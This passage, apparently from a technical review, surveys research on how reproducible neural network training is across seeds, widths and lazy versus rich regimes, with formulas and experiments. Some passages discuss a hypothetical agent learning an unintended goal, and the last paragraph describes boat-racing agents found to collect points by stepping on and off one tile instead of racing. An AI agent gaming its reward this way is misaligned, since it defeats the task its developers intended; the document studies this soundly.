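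Bordelon and Pehlevan trace the reduction to the way errors and the kernel affect each other over time. A seed that starts with too small a kernel learns slowly, so its error stays large for longer and its features change more, which partly corrects the bad start. In lazy training the kernel is fixed, so this correction can't happen. Noise in the kernel's separate contributions doesn't explain the reduction, because it rises with γ.

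More data and more layers weaken the result. With P training examples and N neurons per layer, the variance summed over the training set is of order P/N, and the leading approximation fails once P is comparable to N. Language models train on far more examples than they have neurons in a layer, so the formula doesn't directly cover them. In a four-layer linear network, noise accumulated from layer to layer. Stronger feature learning produced a higher peak in the variance of the training error, but the final kernel was still less noisy relative to its size. The derivation also meets a physics standard of rigour but is not a formal proof.

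Small networks can also behave differently from large ones when variance between runs is low. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that narrow image networks learned more slowly than wide ones even after they averaged eight seeds, so width had changed the mean as well as the spread.

### Whether features come from the data or the starting weights

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, approach reproducibility through the hidden layers. They split a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into hidden activity, and a decoder, which turns hidden activity into outputs. Then they ask how far apart two inputs end up in the hidden layer. If both maps are smooth and flexible enough, the squared distance after training is

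D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

A depends on the starting weights and the distance between the inputs. B is proportional to the distance between the inputs times the distance between their target outputs.

Suppose B = 1. With small initial weights, one seed might have A = 0.1 and another A = 0.2, which give squared distances of about 1.05 and 1.10, a difference of about 5%. With large initial weights, they might have A = 10 and A = 20, which give about 10.1 and 20.05, so the squared distance nearly doubles. The representation therefore depends mostly on the data when initial weights are small and mostly on the random initialization when they are large.

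In van Rossem and Saxe's theory, small initial weights make the representations of two inputs merge if the inputs have the same target. They tested this on XOR, a task with two binary inputs where the answer is whether they differ. A 20-layer network merged both pairs of inputs that share an answer, as predicted. On handwritten digits, predicted and measured distances between representations had a correlation of 0.70, or 0.51 without pairs of digits from the same class. The measured distances were averages over 50 runs, so the correlation doesn't show how closely individual runs agreed. The theory describes only two points at a time, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to whole datasets.

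A representation that is random in this sense can still have reproducible similarities. In a very wide lazy network, for example, the tangent kernel is the same for every seed. Large initial weights are more likely to make similarities vary between seeds in narrower networks, where the random contributions don't average out.

### Long plateaus

Yang and Hu's limit applies when training time doesn't grow with width. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) explain in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that earlier bounds on the squared gap between a finite network and its limit grow roughly as e^T/N, where T is the training time and N is the number of neurons. Long training therefore requires a very wide network to keep the bound small. At T = 20, keeping e^T/N below 0.01 takes about 50 billion neurons.

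Some targets do require long training. Suppose the correct output depends on a single direction in a d-dimensional input space. A random neuron starts nearly perpendicular to that direction, and for harder targets the gradient there is almost zero. The loss then barely changes for a long period, called a plateau. Neurons that happen to start slightly better aligned leave the plateau much earlier. Glasgow and colleagues show this difference in timing in a simulation with d = 32.

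Differences between runs can be amplified when neurons leave the plateau at different times. As a neuron leaves, any small deviation in its position grows. The deviation changes the network's errors, which disturbs the neurons still on the plateau. Those neurons can amplify the disturbance again when they leave.

Glasgow and colleagues prove that, for a class of single-direction targets, this chain stays controlled enough that the width needed to stay near the limit grows only as a power of d. But for the easiest targets in the class, the theorem requires at least d⁵² neurons, or about 10⁷⁸ at d = 32. They don't believe that all their conditions are necessary, so real networks may need far fewer. The theorem shows that long training need not destroy agreement, but it doesn't help in choosing a practical width.

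### Lucky neurons

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studies a harder case, the sparse parity task. The task can be pictured as a light bulb with n switches, where flipping any one of k switches changes whether the bulb is on and the rest have no effect. The network sees random switch settings and whether the bulb is on for each. Knowing only some of the k switches gives no information about the bulb, so partial progress is hard to detect in the loss.

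They prove a limit on what gradient training can achieve with r parameters, T steps and a gradient accurate to within τ, which takes about 1/τ² examples. For at least one choice of the k switches, the chance that training picks up any information about them is at most about

2rT / (τ² C(n, k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k switches from n. With 6 important switches out of 100, a network with 1,000 parameters, 100 steps and 1/τ² = 100 has at most a 1.7 per cent chance. The bound assumes the worst possible errors in the gradient, so ordinary training may do better. It treats luck as a resource that can make up for a shortage of data, parameters or time.

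Luck comes from the starting weights, which by chance make the important switches easier for some neurons to detect. These neurons need fewer examples. Edelman and colleagues compare them to winning lottery tickets, and a wider network is more likely to contain one.

Suppose each neuron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being lucky, and a run succeeds if it has at least one lucky neuron. A network with 1,000 neurons succeeds in about 10 per cent of runs, one with 10,000 in 63 per cent, and one with 100,000 in almost all. The chance that two runs both succeed or both fail is then 83 per cent, 53 per cent and almost 100 per cent. Widening the network at first makes runs less alike, because it raises a low chance of success towards one half. Runs become consistent again only when the network is wide enough that almost every run has a lucky neuron.

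Edelman and colleagues trained about 200,000 networks, 50 for each combination of width and dataset size. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed less data. When width and data were barely sufficient for learning, some networks fitted the training set long before they did well on new examples. A developer who inspected such a run halfway through could easily conclude that it had failed.

Lazy training doesn't depend on a lucky initialization, but any fixed kernel needs on the order of nᵏ examples to learn these parities, however wide the network. With less data, lazy networks would agree mainly in that they all fail to learn the parities.

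### Choosing between equally good solutions

Chance can also decide which solution a network learns when several are equally good. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses networks that learn modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by M. For a while, each hidden neuron learns independently, climbing towards one of many peaks of the same function. When M is odd, every peak corresponds to a wave of a single frequency, and all the peaks are equally high. The starting weights determine which peak a neuron climbs.

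For M = 71 there are 35 frequencies. If each neuron is equally likely to learn any of them, a network with 35 neurons would miss about 13, and different seeds would miss different ones. With 2,048 neurons, the width in one of Tian's experiments, the network would almost certainly learn them all. Tian also shows that once a network has learned some features, the gradient shifts towards those still missing. The seed still determines what each neuron learns, but has much less effect on the set of features the network learns.

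Width helps less when the solutions can't coexist. Suppose a network is balanced between two equally good solutions, and any tilt towards one grows by a factor of e per unit of time. Random starting weights give a tilt of about 1/√N for N neurons. With 10,000 neurons, the tilt starts at about 0.01 and reaches 1 after about 4.6 units. With 100 million, it takes about 9.2. Making the network 10,000 times wider therefore only doubles the time before the random seed determines the solution. The infinite-width limit would not capture this effect, because a perfectly balanced network stays balanced.

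van Rossem and Saxe saw a possible small case of this in the XOR task. A two-layer network merged only one of the two pairs of inputs that share an answer. Nothing in the task favours either pair, so the starting weights presumably chose between them.

This theory suggests what to expect when two goals fit the same training data, though none of it measures learned values. The coin agent's two goals are probably not perfectly symmetric, since one is likely to be easier to learn. So if the data were fixed, very wide agents trained for a moderate time should mostly learn the same goal. But the theorems don't cover training by reward, where a small early difference can change the data the agent gathers next.

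### The same function from different weights

Two runs can compute the same function with very different weights. *Get rich quick*, by Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, gives a minimal example of a single linear neuron with output a(w · x). Doubling a and halving w leaves the output unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. The best solutions therefore form a curve with two branches, one with positive a and one with negative a. The starting weights determine which branch training reaches, but both branches compute the same function if only one function fits the data best.

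Networks with more neurons can also differ in the order of their neurons. Swapping two neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of ten distinct neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Comparing two runs weight by weight can therefore suggest a large disagreement where there is none. Comparing their kernels or their outputs on unfamiliar inputs avoids this problem.

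Mean-field theory implies that reordering the neurons in one wide network can bring it close to another, because the neurons in both are samples from the same distribution. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) uses this to prove that when two-layer networks are trained independently in the mean-field regime, and each neuron in one is matched to a similar neuron in the other, the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. So if neuron 17 responds to coins in one very wide network, a second run should contain a similar neuron, though probably not at position 17.

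## Experiments comparing seeds and network widths in both regimes

The theory predicts that rich networks agree more closely across seeds than lazy ones, and that both kinds agree better as they get wider. But the theorems describe limits that no real network reaches, so they leave open how wide a network has to be and how long the agreement lasts. Several groups have measured this by training networks many times or at many sizes. They compared performance on a task, such as the score each network gives an image's correct label, and none of them measured values. Their test inputs also mostly came from the same source as the training data, and networks that agree on such inputs can still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

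### Twenty seeds on each of twenty datasets

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022), Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues trained many small networks on a simple task. Each input was a point on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the target was a polynomial in the input's position along one fixed direction. The main results come from three-layer networks with 1,000 neurons per layer. For each amount of data, they drew 20 training sets and 20 sets of starting weights, then trained 400 networks, one for each combination. They repeated this for five values of the output scale α, from 0.1 to 20, where larger values make training lazier. Every training step used the whole training set, so the order of the examples had no effect and the seed determined only the starting weights.

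The experiments measured the effect of the seed by averaging the outputs of the 20 networks that shared a training set. Averaging cancels the networks' individual deviations, so the drop in test error estimates the variance across seeds. For instance, if single networks had a typical error of 0.010 and their average had an error of 0.004, seeds would account for 60 per cent of the error.

Richer networks varied less across seeds at any given amount of data. In both regimes, though, this variance accounted for a growing share of the error as the training set grew. With little data, most of the error comes from what the examples leave undetermined, which is the same for every seed. More data removes this shared error, but the differences between the networks' kernels remain.

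They defined the crossover as the amount of data at which seeds cause half of the test error. Richer networks reached it at larger amounts of data. At a fixed α, the crossover grew roughly as the square root of the width N, so a network 100 times wider reached it with about ten times as much data. The square root arises because, on this task, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network trained on P examples falls as 1/P², while the variance from the kernel is of order 1/N. The two are equal when P is about √N.

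The exponent would be different on other tasks. If the infinite-width error falls as P^(−β), the crossover comes at about N^(1/β). Realistic tasks often have β below 2, so the crossover would come later. With β = 0.5, for example, a network ten times wider could use 100 times as much data before reaching it.

These figures exclude what is usually the largest source of disagreement between lazy networks, because Atanasov and colleagues subtracted each network's initial output. The remaining disagreement comes from noise in the kernel. To confirm this, they computed each trained network's tangent kernel and used it for kernel regression, which gave nearly the same test errors as the networks in both regimes. When they trained some networks without the subtraction, the error of the lazy networks rose, while that of the rich networks hardly changed. Rich networks therefore probably have a larger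 advantage in ordinary training than the main results suggest.

The task favoured feature learning, since only one direction out of ten mattered. The experiments also compared lazy training with only moderately rich training. By the conversion α = 1/(γ√N), γ at width 1,000 ranged from about 0.002 in the laziest networks to about 0.3 in the richest.

A smaller experiment gave a similar result with networks trained to tell animals from vehicles in photographs. This time the seed changed the order of the training data as well as the starting weights. The lazier networks were less accurate and, once they had enough data, tended to gain more from averaging.

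### Why a change of width can also be a change of regime

As Karkada warns, widening a network at a fixed α also makes it lazier. So if networks of widths 128 and 2,048 make different predictions, either the width or the regime could be the reason.

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) compared lazy scaling with μP in image networks, setting both up so that training was identical at width 128. Under lazy scaling, wider networks learned more slowly, and their kernels aligned less well with the labels. Under μP, wider networks learned slightly faster, and test errors and kernels converged at smaller widths than under lazy scaling.

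A bad learning rate can cause a second kind of false disagreement. When Vyas and colleagues trained language models under standard scaling with one learning rate for every width, the rate was too high for the widest models, which learned almost nothing. Among the other models, predictions still did not change steadily with width.

The square-root result above has a mild form of the same problem. It compares widths at a fixed α, so the wider networks were also lazier. The kernel-noise explanation doesn't depend on this, but the measured trend reflects the changes in both width and laziness.

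### How wide a network has to be

Vyas and colleagues used μP to hold the strength of feature learning constant, so they could study the effect of width alone. They mostly trained on fresh data, as developers of large language models usually do, so that the networks had little chance to memorize examples. The width beyond which results changed little depended on the task.

| Training data | Network | Length of training | Approximate width needed |
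|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small generated images | Image network with 18 layers | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, about 1 million photographs | Image network with 18 layers | Four passes, with random changes to the images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | Four-layer transformer, the usual type of language model | One pass | 4,000 |

Practitioners use networks of these sizes. The language model GPT-3, from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

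The networks also agreed on individual predictions, which is a stronger result than equal accuracy because two networks that are each right on 90 per cent of images could make their mistakes on different images. Vyas and colleagues therefore tracked the score for the correct answer on one test image, or one hidden word, throughout training. They also measured how far each network's scores were from the widest network's over a whole test set, and found that this distance shrank steadily as width increased.

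The networks' internal features were also similar across widths. In the image networks, the inputs to the neurons in a late layer followed a bell curve before training. Training changed the shape of this distribution considerably, but the new shape was nearly the same at every width. The similarities that hidden layers assign to pairs of inputs also converged, as did the transformers' attention patterns, which control how much each word draws on the others. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even the small jumps in the loss from one batch to the next matched.

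Those jumps could match only because every network saw the same examples in the same order. The groups of seeds that Vyas and colleagues averaged also shared one data order. Their results are therefore good evidence that the starting weights matter little in wide networks, but they don't show the effect of data order, which a new seed would normally change too.

### Agreement that runs out during training

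On CIFAR-5m, networks of moderate width matched one another throughout training. On ImageNet and text, narrower networks matched the wider ones at first and then fell behind. The wider the network, the later this happened. A small model can therefore approximate a large one well early in training but poorly by the end.

The drift was regular enough to forecast, at least for the average loss. At a fixed late point in training, the losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 closely followed

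loss = C N^(−β) + D

where the constants C, β and D depend on the task. A developer could fit this curve to several small models and extrapolate to a larger one. The fitted values of β were well away from 1, the value that the leading finite-width corrections to the mean-field theory predict. The calculations by Bordelon and Pehlevan probably don't describe this late stage of training, then, even though they explain why rich networks agree early on.

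### Narrow networks that agree with one another but not with wide ones

Averaging over seeds also shows how much of the narrow networks' error is common to all seeds. Suppose a very wide network gives the correct answer a score of 0.90, and three narrow ones give it 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. The narrow networks hardly vary, but their average is still 0.20 below the wide network's score. Vyas and colleagues call a gap that remains after averaging "the bias of narrower width."

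In the narrower networks, this bias was much larger than the variance. A single wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones, and the gap was bigger on harder tasks. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence of agreement between sizes. A developer who trains ten small models and finds that they behave alike has learned that the seed matters little at that size, but the large model may still behave differently.

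This looks quite different from the polynomial experiments, where averaging lazy networks gave a result close to the infinite-width one. Those networks were trained on a fixed and fairly small dataset, while most of the later ones were trained on a stream of new examples from harder tasks. Either the stream of new data or the harder tasks might explain the different results.

Vyas and colleagues traced at least part of the bias to the kernel's eigenmodes. In lazy networks trained on a polynomial task, width barely affected the average kernel's eigenvalues, which set how fast each mode is learned. But in narrower networks, more of the target function lay in the slowly learned modes, so these networks take longer to learn the same function. Averaging over seeds doesn't help, because the average kernel also has more of the target in its slow modes. The final kernels of their image networks showed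 a similar pattern. Strong feature learning can reduce the effect.

Repeating the data weakened the agreement further. After many passes over 200,000 images, the networks' training losses still depended on width, even among the widest, although their test results converged. When Vyas and colleagues used 50,000 images and gave half of them noisy labels, the test results also varied with width, the variance across seeds was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wide ones. Training many times on conflicting or mistaken examples may therefore make a model less reproducible.

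### From very lazy to very rich

The polynomial experiments stopped at moderately rich training. In their 2024 sweep, Atanasov and colleagues went much further, varying γ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ in several kinds of image network. They again subtracted the initial output, and they trained on a stream of new or freshly altered images.

The experiments tested whether two networks had learned the same function by plotting one network's score for the correct class against the other's for each image in a test set. If the functions are identical, every point lies on a diagonal line. Pairs of lazy networks came very close to this. Pairs of very rich networks also agreed strongly by the end of training, but a lazy network and a rich one did not agree much.

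Within either regime, networks can agree with one another once the initial output is removed. The regime evidently affects which function a network learns, so a forecast based on lazy networks could be very consistent and still be wrong about rich ones.

This is not a clean test of seeds, because Atanasov and colleagues describe the pairs only as distinct networks, and the members of a pair may have differed in γ. But they repeated most of their runs on handwritten digits with three seeds and found that loss and accuracy barely changed.

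The rich networks agreed only late in training because the length of their initial plateau depends on γ. At a given step, one network may have left the plateau while another is still on it. Their early loss curves lined up when Atanasov and colleagues measured time as ηt/γ, where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. During the plateau, the hidden features were already aligning with the correct labels, so someone who watched only the loss could easily misjudge how the run would end.

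Networks of different widths also stayed closer together at larger γ. This fits the theoretical result that strong feature learning can make finite networks less sensitive to their starting weights, although the comparison here was across widths.

### Depth can change the regime too

Large models usually have more layers than small ones as well as wider layers, and μP in its basic form corrects only for width. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, examined what happens as transformers get deeper. A transformer consists of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total h. To keep the total stable in a network of L blocks, a designer can shrink each contribution:

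h_new = h + L^(−a) F(h)

Here F is the block's function, and the exponent a is between 1/2 and 1. Both ends of this range allow stable training with substantial changes to the features, but they affect laziness differently.

The simplest example is a block that multiplies h by two weights, w₁ and w₂. For all the blocks together to change h by an ordinary amount, each training step has to change each weight by about L^(a−1). The change in the block's output then has two parts:

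- The part that is linear in the weight changes has size L^(−a) × L^(a−1) = 1/L.
- The part that contains the product of the two weight changes has size L^(−a) × L^(2a−2) = L^(a−2).

The straight-line approximation keeps the linear part and drops the nonlinear part. In a network with L blocks, the ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is L^(a−1). If a is 1/2, the ratio is 1/√L, so it falls by a factor of eight when the network goes from 2 blocks to 128. Each block becomes lazier as the network deepens, even though the network as a whole still changes its features. If a is 1, the ratio is the same at every depth. Dey and colleagues call the scaling rule with a = 1 CompleteP.

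In tests on language models with 2 to 128 layers, CompleteP was the only rule that kept the best learning rate the same as depth changed. In models with about 1.5 billion parameters, it also needed 12 per cent less computation than μP, or 34 per cent less when the model had 179 layers.

These experiments show that the problem with width also occurs with depth. If a developer compares a shallow model with a deep one under the wrong rule, the deep model's blocks may be lazier, so a difference in behaviour may not be due to size alone. The experiments measured loss and ease of tuning, so they are not evidence about agreement between seeds.

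### Training larger models for longer

Vyas and colleagues compared networks after the same amount of training, and warned that their results might not carry over if training time grew with width. Developers often train larger models on more data, because that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers with 10 million to 80 million parameters on images and chess games, and simpler seven-layer networks on an artificial task.

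They rescaled each run's loss curve so that its final value was 1:

ℓ(x) = (L(x t*) − L₀) / (L(t*) − L₀)

Here t* is the length of the run, x is the fraction of it completed, L(t) is the loss after training for time t, and L₀ is an estimate of the loss that would remain no matter how large the model or how long the training. After rescaling, the curves for different model sizes were almost identical.

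The reason is simplest when the learning rate is constant. In suitable units, the average loss of a model with p parameters is then roughly

L = L₀ + t^(−u) + p^(−v)

where u and v are positive constants. The most efficient use of computation keeps the last two terms in a fixed ratio, with t*^(−u) = r p^(−v) and r = v/u. Substituting this into the definition of ℓ gives

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−u) + 1) / (r + 1)

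The model size p cancels out. With u = v = 0.5, for example, the reducible loss (the part of the loss above L₀) a quarter of the way through a run is 1.5 times its final value, for a model of any size.

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. When Qiu and colleagues did this, the rescaled curves from different model sizes matched even more closely. For up to the last half of training, they differed less between model sizes than the unscaled reducible loss did between seeds of a single size.

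Dividing each curve by its own final loss removes much of the random variation between runs, since a run that is slightly worse than average near the end tends to finish slightly worse too. A developer doesn't know the final loss in advance, which limits the result's use as a forecast. The result is also about average loss, and two models with the same average can still disagree about particular inputs.

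Comparing training curves is a sensitive way to check that a set of models has been scaled properly. When Qiu and colleagues replaced μP with a constant learning rate across widths in the seven-layer networks, the curves separated, even among small networks whose final losses were nearly identical to those under μP. Equal final loss therefore doesn't establish that networks of different sizes trained in the same way. Qiu and colleagues mostly varied width, but they found similar results when they varied the depth of the transformers.

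### Small disturbances early in training

Training runs can agree in loss and predictions even though the path of training is very sensitive to small changes. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, compared runs that were identical except for a tiny disturbance. When the disturbance came at the start, during what they call a chaotic phase, the runs reliably moved apart towards different low points of the loss. This effect shrank quickly as the disturbance was made later in training.

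They measured the separation in several ways, including the distance between the weights, the similarity of the hidden activity, and how much the loss rises along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Networks that differ in these ways can still make similar predictions. The wide networks that Vyas and colleagues compared started from entirely different weights, and their predictions still agreed closely.

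A lazy network shouldn't have a chaotic phase of this kind. If two runs of an exactly linear model see the same data, the gap δ between their weights follows

dδ/dt = −Hδ

for squared-error loss and very small steps. H is a fixed matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so the gap can shrink or stay the same size, but it can't grow. For a small disturbance to grow in such training, the network's responses to its weights have to change, as they do in feature learning. This makes the close agreement among wide, rich networks more surprising, since their training allows small differences to grow and their predictions still converge.

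A developer who wants two runs to match can have them share weights and data through the chaotic phase. Runs that separate only after that phase should end up much closer together than runs that separate at the first step.

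## Recurrent networks that agree inside but differ on unfamiliar inputs

The experiments on polynomials and images mostly tested networks on inputs like the ones in training. Huang and colleagues tested recurrent networks on trials longer than any in training. They set the strength of feature learning directly and trained many seeds at each setting. Networks with stronger feature learning had more similar internal activity, but their errors on the long trials varied more. The networks never chose between outcomes, so the study compares training regimes but doesn't measure values.

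### 3,400 networks on four tasks

A recurrent network receives its input one time step at a time. It carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, from each step to the next:

h(t) = tanh(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the new input, W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden state. Huang and colleagues used four tasks from neuroscience:

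- Flip-flop memory: several channels carry occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the network must keep reporting the latest pulse on each channel.
- Delayed discrimination: two pulses arrive 5 to 20 steps apart, and the network must report which was stronger.
- Sine wave generation: a constant input gives a frequency, and the network must produce the matching wave.
- Path integration: the network receives a direction and a speed at every step and must keep track of its position.

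They trained 50 networks from different starting weights in each condition, 3,400 in all, mostly with 128 hidden neurons. They stopped training each network three passes through the data after its error reached a threshold set for its task. Without this rule, a network that had learned less could be mistaken for one that had found a different solution.

The experiments compared training regimes by varying γ under μP. A check confirmed that the weights moved further and the tangent kernel rotated more at larger γ.

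### Three ways to compare two networks

The internal comparison looks at how activity changes over time. Huang and colleagues recorded each network's hidden states on the training trials and fitted a linear rule that predicts the next state from recent ones. If A and B are the rules for two networks, the distance between them is

d = min ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

where the minimum is over all rotations and reflections C. It therefore doesn't matter which neurons carry a pattern. Two networks whose activity circles by 10 degrees per step are at distance zero even if different neurons take part, while rates of 10 and 20 degrees give a distance of about 0.25. Averaging over the 1,225 pairs in a group of 50 gives the group's internal variation. Two halves of a single network's own trials differed by about a tenth as much as two separate networks did, so the differences between networks were not just noise.

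They compared the weights by measuring the distance between the two recurrent weight matrices W, after reordering the neurons to make that distance as small as possible. This measure still counts some differences that have no effect, such as flipping the sign of every weight into and out of one neuron.

To measure how much the networks' behaviour differed on unfamiliar inputs, the researchers doubled the length of the trials, or of the delay in the discrimination task, and calculated the standard deviation of the 50 networks' mean squared errors.

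### How the regime, task and size changed agreement

| Change | Internal dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | More varied |
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | Less varied |
| More neurons, with γ fixed | More alike | More alike | Less varied |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | More alike | More alike | Less varied |

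Stronger feature learning probably makes the weights differ more between networks because training moves them further from their random starting points. The networks develop similar dynamics with quite different connections.

Huang and colleagues wrote in one sentence of a 2026 blog post that rich networks also converge in their off-distribution behaviour. This appears to be a mistake, because the next paragraph and the paper's results show the opposite.

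Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or asking for a second output. Harder tasks moved the weights further and rotated the kernel more, so they made training richer. Yet they reduced the variation in behaviour, while making training richer by raising γ on a fixed task increased it. The extra demands of a hard task must therefore narrow the solutions by more than the richer training spreads them. Someone who measured richness but compared only easy and hard tasks would have concluded that richer training makes behaviour more consistent.

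The width experiments fixed γ at 1, and the most detailed sweep covered 12 sizes from 32 to 512 neurons. Under standard scaling, larger networks drift towards laziness, which can make their dynamics vary more and hide the benefit of size. μP didn't remove this drift completely. On delayed discrimination, the larger networks were still slightly lazier but agreed more, so laziness can't explain the improvement.

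Each penalty adds a term to the loss. The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. The low-rank penalty confines the recurrent weights to a few dominant patterns. Huang and colleagues reason that both penalties remove features the task doesn't need, so less of the network depends on the random seed.

The finding of internal agreement is about the rules by which the networks' activity evolves. Stronger feature learning didn't consistently make networks more alike when their hidden states were compared at matching moments, without regard to how each state leads to the next.

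### Why similar dynamics can give different errors

Suppose two networks each store a number, and one keeps all of it at each step while the other keeps 99 per cent. Their rules differ by only 0.01. The second network still has 82 per cent of the number after 20 steps and 67 per cent after 40. Because the weights are the same at every step, a difference too small to matter in training can grow on a longer trial. The fitted rule also describes only the states that a network visits on training trials, and a long trial can take the network into other states.

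This explains why networks that agree internally can still differ on unfamiliar inputs, but not why the richer networks varied more. Huang and colleagues suspect that stronger feature learning causes overfitting by fitting a network too closely to its training trials. They support this with the finding that in delayed discrimination, sine wave generation and path integration, the average error on long trials rose along with the spread between networks. They don't list flip-flop memory, perhaps because a network that stores only +1 or −1 can correct small drifts, while a continuous value, such as a pulse's strength or a position, can drift gradually.

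Overfitting is still a hypothesis. The rich and lazy networks reached about the same training error, so the rich ones did not fit the training data more exactly. If they overfit, their fit would have to depend more on the length of the trials.

The higher average error also makes the spread harder to interpret. If stronger feature learning multiplied every network's error by the same factor, the standard deviation would rise even though the networks varied no more relative to their average. For example, doubling errors of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 to 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24 doubles the standard deviation, but the lowest and highest are still 20 per cent from the middle. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would help to distinguish this scaling from an increase in relative variation.

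This result is a reason to be cautious about applying the theory of wide networks to finite ones. Variation fell as the networks got wider, which fits the theory, but the effect of γ at 128 neurons does not fit it. A larger γ increased the spread of errors here, whereas it reduced the variation on a new input in the one-point example.

### Networks that fall into a few types

The standard deviation of the networks' error sizes doesn't measure how varied their strategies are. On a long trial, one network might produce a sine wave that runs slightly fast and another a wave that runs equally slow. Their errors could be the same size, so the standard deviation would be zero even though they fail in opposite ways. Conversely, 50 networks might all forget in the same way but at different speeds, which would give a large standard deviation with only one strategy.

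An earlier paper, *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Turner, Dabholkar and Barak, 2021), sorted networks by strategy, beginning with a network of two neurons. Its state starts at (1, 0) and must be at (0, 1) at time 10. Among 10,000 trained copies, some came to rest near the target, some settled into a repeating loop near it, and some passed through it and faded to zero. The loss depends only on the state at time 10, so it doesn't distinguish these behaviors.

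The same thing happened on a timing task. The network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and must produce a third after the same interval. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks with 20 to 50 neurons, simulated each for a very long time, and reduced its behaviour to a small graph of states and the transitions between them. Only a few distinct graphs appeared, and four of them described 93 per cent of the networks.

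The types behaved differently outside the trained range. Some networks reused one path of hidden states for both waits. The first pulse started a countdown from the longest trained interval, and the second sent the network back to an earlier point on the path. If the countdown ended before the second pulse arrived, the network gave its answer too early. Another network went into a repeating cycle when the first wait was too long.

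A classifier that used only a network's activity on the trained intervals predicted its type better than chance. It often confused the two most common types, which behave similarly during those intervals and differ only after the answer. Inspecting a network on familiar inputs can therefore help a forecaster, but only where the strategies already differ on those inputs.

Some tasks seem to leave much less room for different strategies. On another task, in which a cue tells the network which of two signals to add up, the networks' responses to unfamiliar inputs differed only in degree. Turner and colleagues conjecture that tasks requiring a meaningful output at every moment leave less freedom than tasks requiring a single answer at the end. They did not vary γ, so their experiments don't show whether rich or lazy training produces more types.

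### What this means for goals

The coin agent's two possible goals are more like types of network that extrapolate differently than like differences in error size. Fifty agents might all run past a moved coin but hit obstacles at different rates, so their scores would vary even though they had the same goal. The long trials in the study by Huang and colleagues still had one correct answer, and the researchers leave tasks with several distinct solutions to future work. Their result therefore isn't evidence that richer training makes goals less reproducible.

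In the recurrent networks, stronger feature learning made internal activity during training tasks more similar across networks, but it also increased the spread of their errors on unfamiliar inputs. This weakens the case for inferring that ten agents have the same goal because their internal activity is nearly identical on the training levels. A developer would still have to move the coin to see which agents chase it. To find out how the training regime affects the goal, someone would need to train many agents at each of several values of γ and count how many chase the coin.

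Longer trials are also only one kind of unfamiliar input. They require a network to continue a familiar activity, while moving the coin separates two things that always appeared together in training. A training regime could easily make networks more consistent in one case and less consistent in the other.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tested whether agreement between seeds means that a task has only one good solution. For each of three memory and integration tasks, they trained 40 ordinary networks, with ten seeds at each of four sizes of starting weights. The size of the starting weights can also shift the training regime. On the task with a cue and two signals, all the networks found essentially the same solution, which stores the running total as a position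 along a line of nearly stable states.

They then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one:

total loss = task loss + λS

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear formula can predict the ordinary network's activity from the new network's. S excludes the part of the activity that drives the output, since two networks that solve the same task must share that part.

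The penalized networks stored information in oscillations instead of stable states. They usually performed somewhat worse under training conditions but sometimes better under harder ones. On a task that required remembering an angle, one of them clearly beat the ordinary networks when the noise was high and the memory period long, but it did worse when the memory period was short. Qian and Pehlevan analysed only two penalized networks per task, so it is unclear how often such networks do better. Still, the tasks allowed other solutions, so the ordinary networks evidently reached similar ones because of how they were trained.

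In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) searched for alternative solutions without training from scratch. Their method takes a small step from a trained network in a direction that barely affects the outputs, corrects any change in the outputs, and repeats. On a flip-flop memory task, it found networks that still solved the task but used very different dynamics. One lost its memories during long periods without input, and another recovered less well when its hidden state was disturbed.

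They also applied the method to agents in a small boat-racing game. An agent earns points for entering marked tiles in the clockwise direction, but it can also earn them by repeatedly stepping on and off one tile, without completing a lap. Ten agents trained on their actual progress around the track all learned to go round it. Starting from each agent, they searched for different behaviour that would earn as many points, and three of the ten ended up stepping on and off a tile. Because the search targeted different behaviour, three in ten isn't an estimate of how often ordinary training would produce it.

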